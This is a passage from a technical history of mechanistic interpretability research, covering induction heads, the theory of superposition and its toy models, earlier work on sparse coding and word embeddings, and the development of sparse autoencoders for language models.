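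The group did not run these removal experiments on its full-scale series, whose largest model had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The evidence for these models was mostly correlational. It was also coarser, with about 15 snapshots of each model during training, compared with 200 for each small model. In the largest model, the researchers found heads that passed the test with random tokens and also did something more abstract. One attended to the corresponding words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another helped to label pairs of words by category and put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples from the right category. Induction heads can therefore do more than literal copying, but these few examples are weak evidence of what share of in-context learning such heads provide.

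Olsson and colleagues themselves suggested that the jump might instead mark the point where a model first learns to combine heads across layers, and that induction heads might be only one of several mechanisms that result. Larger models have more heads and so more room for the other mechanisms. Oddly, the paper's measure is also about the same after the jump for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. Large models gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens of a text. The measure therefore probably misses much of what people usually call in-context learning, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

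Other researchers also found support for the small-model result. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, described his team's test on two-layer attention-only models. The team replaced each head's attention weights with idealized ones and measured how much of the head's contribution to the model's predictions survived. For the previous-token head, perfect attention to the previous token preserved 99%. For the induction head, a simple rule of matching the current token preserved about 65%, and matching two tokens in a row added another 10%, which left about a quarter unexplained. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student, found likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Theorists have since studied how induction heads form, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that they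 form later when contexts are longer.

### Research that did not come through vision

Elhage and colleagues set out to do for language models what the Circuits thread had done for InceptionV1. They kept the aim of explaining a whole computation from the weights, and the rule that a weight can be interpreted only if the things it connects are understood. Olah, who had worked on the Circuits thread, led the new project. But they wrote that the approach needed serious rethinking for language models, and their equations use none of the findings from vision. The derivation uses no feature visualization, catalogue of neurons or claim about universality, so a mathematician who didn't know the vision work could have done it.

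Elhage and colleagues credited Dong and colleagues with deriving the same structure of paths earlier, while studying what attention networks can express. They also wrote that most of their own mathematical observations were not new, and that their contribution was to use them to interpret models.

Researchers were already studying attention heads before *Zoom In*. In June 2019, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, studied BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words. They treated each of its 144 heads as a classifier that picks the word that receives the most attention. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, while the best rule that always chose a word in a fixed position, such as two places to the left, got 40%. Another linked mentions of the same person or thing correctly 65% of the time, close to the 69% of a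 simple rule-based system. Four heads put more than half their attention on the previous token, so researchers had described previous-token heads, one of the two parts of an induction circuit, two and a half years before Elhage and colleagues put the parts together.

Clark and colleagues mainly described what attention heads attend to, which doesn't establish how this affects the output. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured such effects by adapting a statistical technique that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had set out in 2001. To illustrate with a medical case, a drug may affect a patient directly, and also indirectly by causing headaches for which the patient takes aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated a neuron or head like the aspirin, as an intermediate step through which the input can affect the output.

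They applied the method to gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio y of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To find how much of such a change passes through one component, they kept the original text but set that component to the value it would have had with the changed text:

indirect effect = y(original text, component from changed text) / y(original text) − 1.

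They averaged this over many sentences. In a related test, they swapped "she" and "he" in sentences about two people and found that changing just ten of the 144 heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 matched the effect of changing all of them. The experiment identifies the heads that matter but doesn't explain how their weights produce the effect. Still, it gives causal evidence about a full language model, including its MLPs, which the weight-reading approach could not yet provide. The paper appeared in April 2020, a month after *Zoom In*, so it could hardly have depended on that work.

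Later in 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist published the logit lens. This method applies W_U, the table that normally converts the final stream into scores, to the stream after each earlier layer. This produces provisional predictions that usually get closer to the final one layer by layer. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that the logit lens uses the same linear structure as their framework, but they preferred to break the stream into its separate contributions.

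By the end of 2020, researchers outside the vision work had found previous-token heads, used the additive structure of the residual stream, and could test the causal effect of a head. None of them had used weights to explain how two heads carry out an algorithm. Redwood's work wasn't an independent discovery, because Anthropic's had partly inspired it. The vision circuits were therefore not a technical prerequisite, but the result may well have come sooner because of them, since they gave Olah a reason to expect readable algorithms in the weights. A funder who shared that expectation could have paid for the same attempt earlier.

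How much earlier this work could have been done depends on when its outside inputs became available. The most important was the transformer, which dates from 2017. BERT in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019 then gave researchers outside the large companies models to study. The toy models typically had 12 small attention heads in each layer, so a university group could have trained them soon after 2017, but there was less reason to do so before GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to in-context learning. The comparison across model sizes needed a large laboratory, because it used a series of models that Anthropic had trained for several projects.

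Elhage and colleagues wrote that the framework came out of about a year of conversations and experiments among four people. Soares expected this sort of conceptual work to be slow and hard to divide, and a larger team might not have finished it much faster. But a year is short compared with the 25-year pieces in his example.

### The other two-thirds

The framework left out MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a normal transformer's layers. If the residual stream has d dimensions, the four weight matrices of a standard attention layer have about 4d² entries in total. The MLP usually has 4d neurons, each with d incoming and d outgoing weights, or 8d² in total. Elhage and colleagues thought they could explain even less than the remaining third, because many attention heads exchange information with MLPs.

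The method of multiplying out paths doesn't work for an MLP because of the function g. Suppose g replaces negative numbers with zero, and a neuron receives +3 along one path and −2 along another. Its activation is g(3 − 2) = 1. Treating the paths separately would give g(3) + g(−2) = 3. The effect of one path depends on what arrives along the others, so the output can't be split into independent terms.

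That left the neuron-by-neuron approach from vision. Elhage and colleagues saw reasons for optimism, because g makes features more likely to line up with single neurons and an MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. But they found the neurons much harder to explain than they had hoped. The main exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through the model, many of which responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. Amodei recalls that the vast majority of neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts.

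In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) said that language models had fewer interpretable neurons than vision models. He did not think such neurons were harder to recognize in text than in images, and the tools were probably not the cause. He described Lexiscope, Anthropic's language version of a neuron browser he had helped build for vision models at OpenAI. It shows the texts that activate a neuron and lets a researcher edit a text and watch the activation change, which is not possible in the same way with a photograph.

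Two other groups approached MLPs without the framework. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, first posted in 2020, Mor Geva and colleagues treated each neuron's incoming weights as a key that matches patterns in the text, and its outgoing weights as a value that makes certain next tokens more likely. They took a sample of neurons, collected the text that activated each one most, and asked people to look for patterns in it. The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron in the sample, and 3.6 on average. Some of these patterns may have been related, but the result is consistent with neurons having several meanings.

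*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues, studied how a model recalls facts without asking what single neurons mean. The group gave the model sentences to complete, such as one about the city where the Space Needle stands, and added noise to its representation of the subject so that it no longer gave the right answer. They then restored its internal activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. MLPs in the middle layers had a large effect, and the group could make the model state a different fact by changing the weights of one of them. This method extended the kind of intervention that Vig and colleagues had used, and Yonatan Belinkov was an author of both papers. Bau had led *Network Dissection*, which links the paper to earlier vision research, but not to the research on circuits. Locating a fact may be less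 informative than it seems, because Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that a fact's location barely predicted which layer was best to edit.

These methods could find an important MLP and even change what it did, but they didn't explain its computation neuron by neuron. Polysemantic neurons were again the main obstacle to such an explanation, and researchers couldn't trace whole computations through MLPs until 2024. These neurons had been publicly known in vision models since 2017, and anyone who inspected GPT-2's MLP neurons could have found them in a language model. But success with attention made the problem more conspicuous, because MLPs were now the largest part of the model that nobody could interpret. In his 2023 talk, Olah said he worried more about this problem than about the size of the models.

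## 2022: the theory of superposition

In 2022, Anthropic's interpretability team responded to polysemantic neurons in two ways. In June it published a change to the transformer's architecture that it hoped would give more MLP neurons a single meaning. In September it published a theory of why one neuron can have several meanings.

### Making neurons compete

In an ordinary MLP, the function g acts on each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with a function that makes the neurons in a layer compete. If x is the list of the neurons' inputs,

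SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

Softmax gives most of the weight to the largest numbers, so a strong input to one neuron suppresses weaker inputs to the others. The list (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature therefore keeps almost all its strength if it sits on one neuron but loses most of it if it is spread over four.

The new function alone made neurons easier to read, but models using it performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. The team recovered the lost performance by adding a normalization step, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard size. Models with both changes, with up to about 50 billion parameters, performed about as well as ordinary models.

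Some of the authors then compared neurons from the two kinds of model without knowing which was which. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two looking at the texts that activated it most, and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%. They examined 60 neurons from each model, so the 64-layer difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance.

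The new models also gave the team its first good view of early MLP layers, where it had made almost no progress. The team found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In the middle layers, one neuron responded to numbers only when they counted people.

But the normalization step may have let superposition back in. It rescales each vector to a standard size, so it can restore a feature that SoLU has just shrunk. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the networks were still spreading some features over many neurons, at activations too low for an evaluator to notice. They later lost confidence in the test too, because a neuron can have one meaning at its strongest activations and several at weaker ones. Someone checking such a model for dangerous behaviour might therefore think they understood a whole layer after interpreting only its strongest activations.

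The team considered the results moderate evidence for the superposition hypothesis, because performance fell when spreading features became harder and recovered when it became easier. However, they had originally added the normalization step to improve training, which may explain part of the recovery.

### A network with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so nobody can check directly whether it stores more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by training very small networks on invented features. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A high S makes features sparse, meaning that each one is rarely active. The network has to compress the n numbers into a shorter list h of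 m numbers and then recover them:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the bias b is a list of constants that training sets along with W. Each column Wᵢ of the table W is the direction that represents feature i in the m-dimensional space. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature:

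L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)².

If two directions overlap, an active feature also changes the output for the other one, by an amount proportional to their dot product Wᵢ · Wⱼ. Elhage and colleagues called this interference. In a version without the ReLU, and with simpler inputs, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)².

The sum over single features falls as the network represents more of them, and the sum over pairs rises with any overlap, positive or negative. In this linear model, storing more than m features never reduces the total loss, so training keeps the m most important features and drops the rest.

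The ReLU changes the balance. When features are rare, most inputs have no active feature or just one, and inputs with one account for most of the loss. For one feature active at full strength, the loss becomes

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)².

Negative overlap now adds no error, and a negative bias can cancel a small positive overlap. When all features were always active, networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions stored the five most important ones, as a linear model would. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones.

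### Five features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case can be worked out by hand. It has five directions of length 1 in a plane, 72 degrees apart, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbours have a dot product of cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and directions two steps apart have cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The table shows the network's outputs when the bias is zero and every active feature has the value 1.

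| Active features | WᵀWx for features 1 to 5 | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the only errors are the two values of 0.31, which a bias can remove. If the squared length of each direction increases to 1.45 and every bias is −0.45, feature 1 comes out as 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbours as 0.31 × 1.45 − 0.45 ≈ 0. But a feature with the value 0.5 now comes out as about 0.28, so training has to compromise between the two kinds of error.

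When features 1 and 3 are active together, no bias can correct the output. Feature 2's direction lies midway between theirs, so the output for feature 2 is the strongest even though it is absent. How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on 2.3% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time.

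The pentagon must also produce less error than simpler arrangements. Suppose exactly one of the five features is active, with the value 1, and all five are equally important. If two features get an axis each and the other three are dropped, the average squared error is 0.6. Storing four features as two opposite pairs and dropping the fifth reduces it to 0.2. The pentagon gives 0.19, even without a bias. Elhage and colleagues found the same order in trained networks with five features of unequal importance. The networks stored two features when all were always active, two opposite pairs when each was absent 80% of the time, and a pentagon when each was absent 90% of the time.

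### Sudden changes and regular shapes

With only two features and one dimension, it is possible to calculate when sharing begins to pay. The network can drop feature 2 (W = [1, 0]), drop feature 1 (W = [0, 1]), or store them as opposites (W = [1, −1]). Let feature 1 have importance 1 and feature 2 importance I, and let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active. Without a bias, the average losses are

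dropping feature 2: Ip/3

dropping feature 1: p/3

storing both: p²(1 + I)/6.

Storing both features causes errors only when both are active, so the loss from this option depends on p² and shrinks fastest as features become rarer. If I = 0.1, storing both becomes the best of the three options once p falls below about 0.18, and the best W jumps from [1, 0] to [1, −1].

Elhage and colleagues saw similar jumps in trained networks and called them a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. This encouraged them because it suggested that networks might have a state with no superposition. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, again without a bias, and found that some of the transitions were smooth. He also found a solution in which both features point the same way. The sharp boundaries therefore come partly from comparing only a few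 arrangements.

Larger networks produced more elaborate arrangements. To describe them, the team defined the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1. In the pentagon, D = 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5, which is what one would expect from five features sharing two dimensions equally. When the team trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values of D clustered at a few fractions. These matched opposite pairs (1/2), triangles (2/3), tetrahedra (3/4), pentagons (2/5) and a twisted box called a square antiprism (3/8). Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how charges that repel each other will spread out on a sphere.

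The team wrote that some of this seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably in part a peculiarity of the toy model. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation. It assumes that the features use up all the available dimensions and proves that they must then separate into groups, each in its own subspace at right angles to the others. Within a group, the features' directions spread out evenly.

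The shapes changed when the features were not alike. When one feature in the pentagon was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the model dropped the rare feature. Features that always occurred together tended to be at right angles, while those that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. The last result fits the guess in *Zoom In* about why InceptionV1 could mix cars and dogs.

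### Computing with mixed neurons

Computing with features is more useful to a network than storing them. The team also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which could now be negative. A network can do this exactly with two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. The team gave networks with 40 neurons 100 features.

When the features were always active, each neuron represented a single feature. As the features became active less often, a few neurons came to represent several of the less important ones, and eventually all the neurons were highly polysemantic. The networks still computed a useful approximation. Elhage and colleagues proposed that real networks might be noisy simulations of much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron.

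In between, the networks resembled real ones. They had both clean and mixed neurons, and many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. The theory could also explain why InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are more specific and therefore rarer. Researchers already knew these facts when they built the model, so the facts support the theory less strongly than a successful prediction would.

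### How far the toy model carries over

Before publication, researchers at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced many of the results with their own code. This rules out a simple mistake, but it doesn't show that large networks behave the same way. Redwood also found that the boundaries between the phases depended heavily on the activation function. Elhage and colleagues expected the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure that the shapes would.

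Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so finding polysemantic neurons in a real network doesn't confirm the theory. For example, two neurons might represent two features in the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both features, but there are no more features than neurons, and the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles. The online essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes better evidence from a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues. They found many polysemantic neurons in the Pythia family of language models and recovered clean concepts by combining a few of them, which shows that features were spread over several neurons. But superposition also requires more features than dimensions, and recovering some concepts doesn't establish how many features there are.

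Much of the toy model's regular geometry depends on features occurring independently, which is unrealistic for language. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studied correlated features. It reports that directions for the months are arranged according to which months tend to be active together, and notes that the shapes other researchers found for categories in language models differ from the regular ones in the toy model. So the general idea of superposition could be right for language models even if pentagons and tetrahedra are rare in them.

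Superposition would also make weights harder to interpret. If features overlap, some of the apparent connections between them are side effects of the overlap, with no useful function. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to explaining a whole model rather than its behaviour on one example. Researchers still dispute whether superposition is the main reason for mixed neurons in real networks, and research on single neurons in 2026 has weakened the case for it.

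### Earlier forms of the idea

Most of the ideas behind the theory were much older than 2022. In 1996, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field described sparse coding, also called dictionary learning. The method finds a set of small patterns and represents each patch of a natural photograph as a sum of only a few of them. The patterns it found looked like the edges that cells in the visual cortex respond to. In a 1997 paper, Olshausen and Field used more patterns than each patch had dimensions, just as superposition involves more features than dimensions.

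Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that grew quickly in the mid-2000s, studies when it is possible to recover a long list of numbers from a shorter list of mixtures of them. In general it is impossible. But if only k of the n numbers are nonzero, a number of mixtures proportional to k log(n/k) is enough. Elhage and colleagues used this result to limit how many features their toy model could store. With a chance p of being active, about pn features are active at once, so the number of dimensions must be at least

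m ≥ c · n · p · log(1/p),

for some constant c. Reducing p from 1% to 0.1% raises the maximum number of features by a factor of about 6.7, but for a fixed p, doubling the dimensions only doubles it. The network therefore can't use nearly as many directions as the geometric argument in *Zoom In* allowed, if the number of active features grows with the total.

Cognitive scientists had also long debated how groups of neurons represent things. In 1990, Paul Smolensky showed how to represent a structure, such as a sentence with a subject and an object, by multiplying each item's vector by a vector for its role and adding the results. *Relational Composition* (2024) argues that interpretability researchers can still learn from older research on combining vectors, because they may miss information about relations if they look only for directions that are meaningful on their own.

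This older research often used the term "distributed representation" for both composition and superposition. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separated the two with examples that Simon Thorpe had published in 1989. Four shapes in four colours make 16 possible objects. A compositional code can represent any of them with four neurons for shape and four for colour, and its features don't overlap. A code that uses superposition needs only four neurons to give each object its own on-off pattern, because 2⁴ = 16, but two objects shown together produce a confused pattern.

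The closest precedent came from research on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what such a vector contains when a word has several meanings. They argued that the vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted sum:

v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(clothing) + α₂ v(drawn match) + α₃ v(physical act) + …

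Under their model of how text is produced, each meaning of a two-meaning word is weighted by the proportion of the time it occurs. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial words with two meanings, trained new vectors, and compared these with the predicted sums. With ten pairs, the average cosine similarity was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. It stayed above 0.7 even when they merged about 90% of the vocabulary.

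They then used sparse coding to recover the meanings without being told what they were. Given the word vectors v_w, the method looks for a set of shared directions Aⱼ that minimizes

Σ_w ‖v_w − Σⱼ α_wⱼ Aⱼ‖²,

with only a few nonzero weights α_wⱼ for each word. The best results came from about 2,000 directions in a space of 300 dimensions, with at most five per word. For "tie", one direction lay near "trousers" and "blouse", another near "scoreline" and "goalless", and a third near "wires" and "cables". The last one or two directions for a word were often mistakes, such as one for "tie" that lay near "soprano" and "baritone". In a test of picking out a word's true meanings from a list, the method did about as well as non-native speakers of English.

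In 2016, Arora and colleagues described word vectors with more features than dimensions, explained this mathematically, and gave a method for separating the features. But word vectors are the end product of training and contain no neurons to explain. The paper did not address when a network would use superposition, or whether it could compute with overlapping features.

### What the theory needed

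The first version of *Toy Models of Superposition* traced the hypothesis to polysemantic neurons and did not mention Arora's group in its history of the idea. In a revised version, Elhage and colleagues called the group's work the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they knew of. The two lines of work may have been connected through Gabriel Goh, although they look independent. According to the revised version, Goh had extended Arora's idea to other kinds of vectors, and he later co-wrote *Zoom In*.

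The link to transformer circuits is weaker. The toy networks contain no attention and process no text, and their mathematics uses none of the results about QK circuits or induction heads. Transformer research did give a reason to study superposition, because nobody could analyze the MLPs without dealing with mixed neurons. But work on vision models had given the same reason earlier, and *Zoom In* had already proposed superposition as the explanation for these neurons.

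Polysemantic neurons were therefore the motivating result, and the toy model did not technically depend on any of the transformer work. The experiments needed ReLU networks, a standard training method and very little computing power, all of which university groups had well before 2017. Someone who read about neuron 55 that year could have built the same toy model. Nobody did for five years, seemingly because researchers first had to decide that the question was worth asking and find a simple enough way to ask it. Once Anthropic had done that, other groups could follow quickly. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reported reproducing several results "with very little fuss".

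### Three ways out

The toy model did not by itself help anyone interpret a language model. But Elhage and colleagues also wrote that a solution would have to provide a way to list all of a model's features. With a complete list, researchers could look for dangers they had not thought of, and they might be able to show that features related to deception play no part in certain circuits. Finding such features would prove little, because a model needs to represent deception to understand a story about it.

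*Toy Models of Superposition* described three ways to deal with superposition. One was to train models without it, as *Softmax Linear Units* had attempted. This was easy in the toy networks, where adding a penalty on the total size of the activations in h removed superposition but raised the loss. The loss could rise much more in a language model, because these models store facts about people who come up less than once in a million tokens. The paper suggested that a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each input, might have room for more neurons with the same amount of computation and so need less superposition.

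Another way was to leave the model as it was and use sparse coding to find its features afterwards. This could not harm the model's performance, but nobody knew how many features to look for. *Toy Models of Superposition* described a search that would start from a table of activations with millions of neurons and billions of tokens, and might look for a thousand times as many features as neurons. The paper called this a major engineering challenge, different from the ones AI laboratories were used to. Developers could also combine the two approaches by reducing superposition during training to make the later search easier.

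Researchers soon put the most effort into finding features in models after training. This approach did not need the theory, since another group had already applied dictionary learning to a transformer's activations in 2021.

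## 2021 to 2024: sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that performs dictionary learning on the activations of a larger one. It converts an activation vector into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and is trained to reconstruct the vector from that list. If training goes well, each number shows how strongly one feature is present, and a researcher can interpret the list even where individual neurons make no sense.

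### One vector through the autoencoder

Anthropic's first long paper on the method, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), used this procedure:

1. Run a language model on a large amount of text, and store the activation vector x of one layer at many different tokens.
2. Encode each vector: f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e).
3. Decode it: x̂ = W_d f + b_d.
4. Adjust the weights W_e and W_d and the biases b_e and b_d to reduce the loss, and repeat with new vectors.

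Leaving out a scaling constant, the loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, whose weight λ the researcher chooses. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and f usually has more entries than x, because superposition involves more features than neurons. The columns all have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the entries of f and lengthening the columns. Nobody specifies in advance which features the autoencoder should find.

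For example, an invented layer has two neurons and a dictionary of three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same three directions, b_d is (1, 1), every entry of b_e is −0.2, and λ is 0.4.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Activation vector x | (3, 1.1) |
| Subtract b_d | (2, 0.1) |
| Multiply by W_e | (2, −0.91, −1.09) |
| Add b_e | (1.8, −1.11, −1.29) |
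| Apply ReLU to get f | (1.8, 0, 0) |
| Decode to get x̂ | (2.8, 1) |

If the first direction stands for legal text, the autoencoder represents this token as legal text with a strength of 1.8 and the other two features as absent. The squared error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05 and the penalty is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, so the loss is 0.77.

Reconstruction error alone could not have picked out this description. The three directions add up to zero, so f = (2.8, 1, 1) gives exactly the same x̂. The penalty term rules out that alternative, whose entries add up to 4.8 and give a penalty of 1.92.

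But the penalty also makes training underestimate the strength. A strength of 2 would reduce the squared error to 0.01, but it would raise the penalty to 0.80 and the total loss to 0.81, so training settles on 1.8. Researchers call this systematic underestimate "shrinkage". The remaining error of 0.1 may be noise or a trace of a feature that the dictionary lacks.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

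To find out how much these errors matter, researchers put x̂ into the model in place of x and let it finish its prediction. Bricken and colleagues compared the resulting loss with the loss after deleting the layer's output altogether:

share recovered = (loss without layer − loss with x̂) / (loss without layer − original loss).

Their main dictionary recovered 79%, and one 32 times as large recovered 94.5%. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because they are measured against a model with a whole layer missing, which is a very low standard. The team also found that it could reach similarly high percentages by training a new model with a small MLP. The unrecovered part also matters for safety, because rare features contribute little to the average loss. A dictionary could therefore score well and still lack the feature an investigator needs.

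Researchers can change a feature without damaging the rest of the activation. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) split each vector into the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error, changed one feature in the reconstruction, and added the error back. Restoring the error keeps the model working normally, but the unexplained part of the vector still influences the output.

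### A dictionary for BERT

The technique existed before the problem it was later used to address. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues used sparse coding to convert word vectors into longer vectors made up mostly of zeros, and in 2016 Arora's group used it to separate the different meanings of a word. Anant Subramanian and colleagues did similar work in 2018 with SPINE, a method based on a sparse autoencoder.

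In March 2021, eighteen months before *Toy Models of Superposition*, Yun, Chen and colleagues moved from word vectors to the inside of a transformer, BERT, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. The four researchers were at Facebook, Berkeley and New York University, and one of them, Bruno Olshausen, had introduced sparse coding with David Field in 1996.

The group learned a single dictionary for the outputs of all 12 layers. For each vector x of 768 numbers, they looked for non-negative coefficients α that minimize

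½ ‖x − Φα‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ,

where the columns of Φ are the directions, and then adjusted Φ. This is nearly the same objective as an SAE's. The difference is that an SAE computes f in a single pass, while Yun and colleagues ran a search of up to 1,000 steps for each small batch of vectors. Even so, training took about two days on one consumer graphics card.

One direction they found responded to "left" as a verb, as in leaving a place. In the input layer, it did not distinguish the verb from other uses, such as a left hand. By layer 4, its activation alone identified the verb with an F1 score of 96.5%, a measure that accounts for both misses and false alarms. A version of BERT trained further in grammatical labelling scored 96.3%. Another direction responded to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets. None of its 200 strongest activations in layer 6 fitted that description, but 64.5%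 did in layer 8 and 95.5% in layer 10.

Yun and colleagues also tested a direction for strings of adjectives by rewriting a music review. The direction's activation was 9.5 on the original, 8.2 when they replaced the adjectives with negative ones, and zero on an unrelated sentence. They did not edit BERT's activations to see whether its output changed, so they showed what these directions respond to but not whether BERT uses them.

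Yun and colleagues presented the method as a visualization tool to supplement the small classifiers usually trained to detect grammatical categories in a model's activations. Such classifiers can find only what researchers already know to look for. The paper cites Arora's group but not *Zoom In*, and it does not discuss circuits. They wrote that a dictionary like theirs typically has more directions than the activations have dimensions, though Bricken and colleagues later described this one as having fewer. If so, it could not have recovered all the features of a layer in superposition.

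### From artificial data to language models

The next attempt came from Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who had read the theory of superposition. In December 2022, three months after *Toy Models of Superposition*, they posted Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Conjecture is an AI safety company in London.

They first made artificial activations from known features. There were twice as many features as dimensions, some were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained an SAE on the activations and compared its directions d with the true ones g:

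recovery = the average, over all true features g, of the highest cosine similarity between g and any d.

A perfect score is 1. The group had thought that an SAE might reach a low loss with the wrong directions, and were slightly surprised when it found almost exactly the right ones. It did so with penalties across nearly a tenfold range and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. The result for oversized dictionaries was more useful, because nobody knows how many features a real model has.

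The results on a small language model were unclear. The group had developed three ways to choose the penalty and dictionary size without knowing the true features, and all three produced patterns that differed from those in the artificial data. They also reported very weak evidence that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream had over 100,000 features, and worried that the method might take more compute than training the models themselves. Sharkey later regretted publishing the feature estimate, because many readers took it too seriously. He strongly suspected that the SAEs had needed more training.

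Early in 2023 the same three researchers, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, reported better results on a much smaller model in slides titled *Minor sparse coding update*. Others began to repeat the original experiment. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, posted that June, came with public code, whereas Conjecture had not released its own. It also mentioned that Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had replicated the result.

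Two longer papers followed. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), by a team that Sharkey supervised, came out in September with results on two public language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* came out on 4 October. A few days later, a member of Cunningham's team described the differences between the two papers in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*.

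| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6 and 24 layers | 1 layer |
| Activations | mainly the residual stream (512 or 1,024 dimensions) | MLP (512 neurons) |
| Training vectors | about 10 million | 8 billion |
| Encoder and decoder | same weights | separate weights |
| Features that stopped activating | left alone | restarted during training |

Anthropic ran a very thorough test on a very small model, while Cunningham's group ran a less thorough one on models closer to those in use. Both found interpretable features, so the result did not depend on one group's choices.

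### The 512-neuron model

Anthropic's team had worked on all three approaches in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and one failed. The team trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible, but the neurons still had several meanings.

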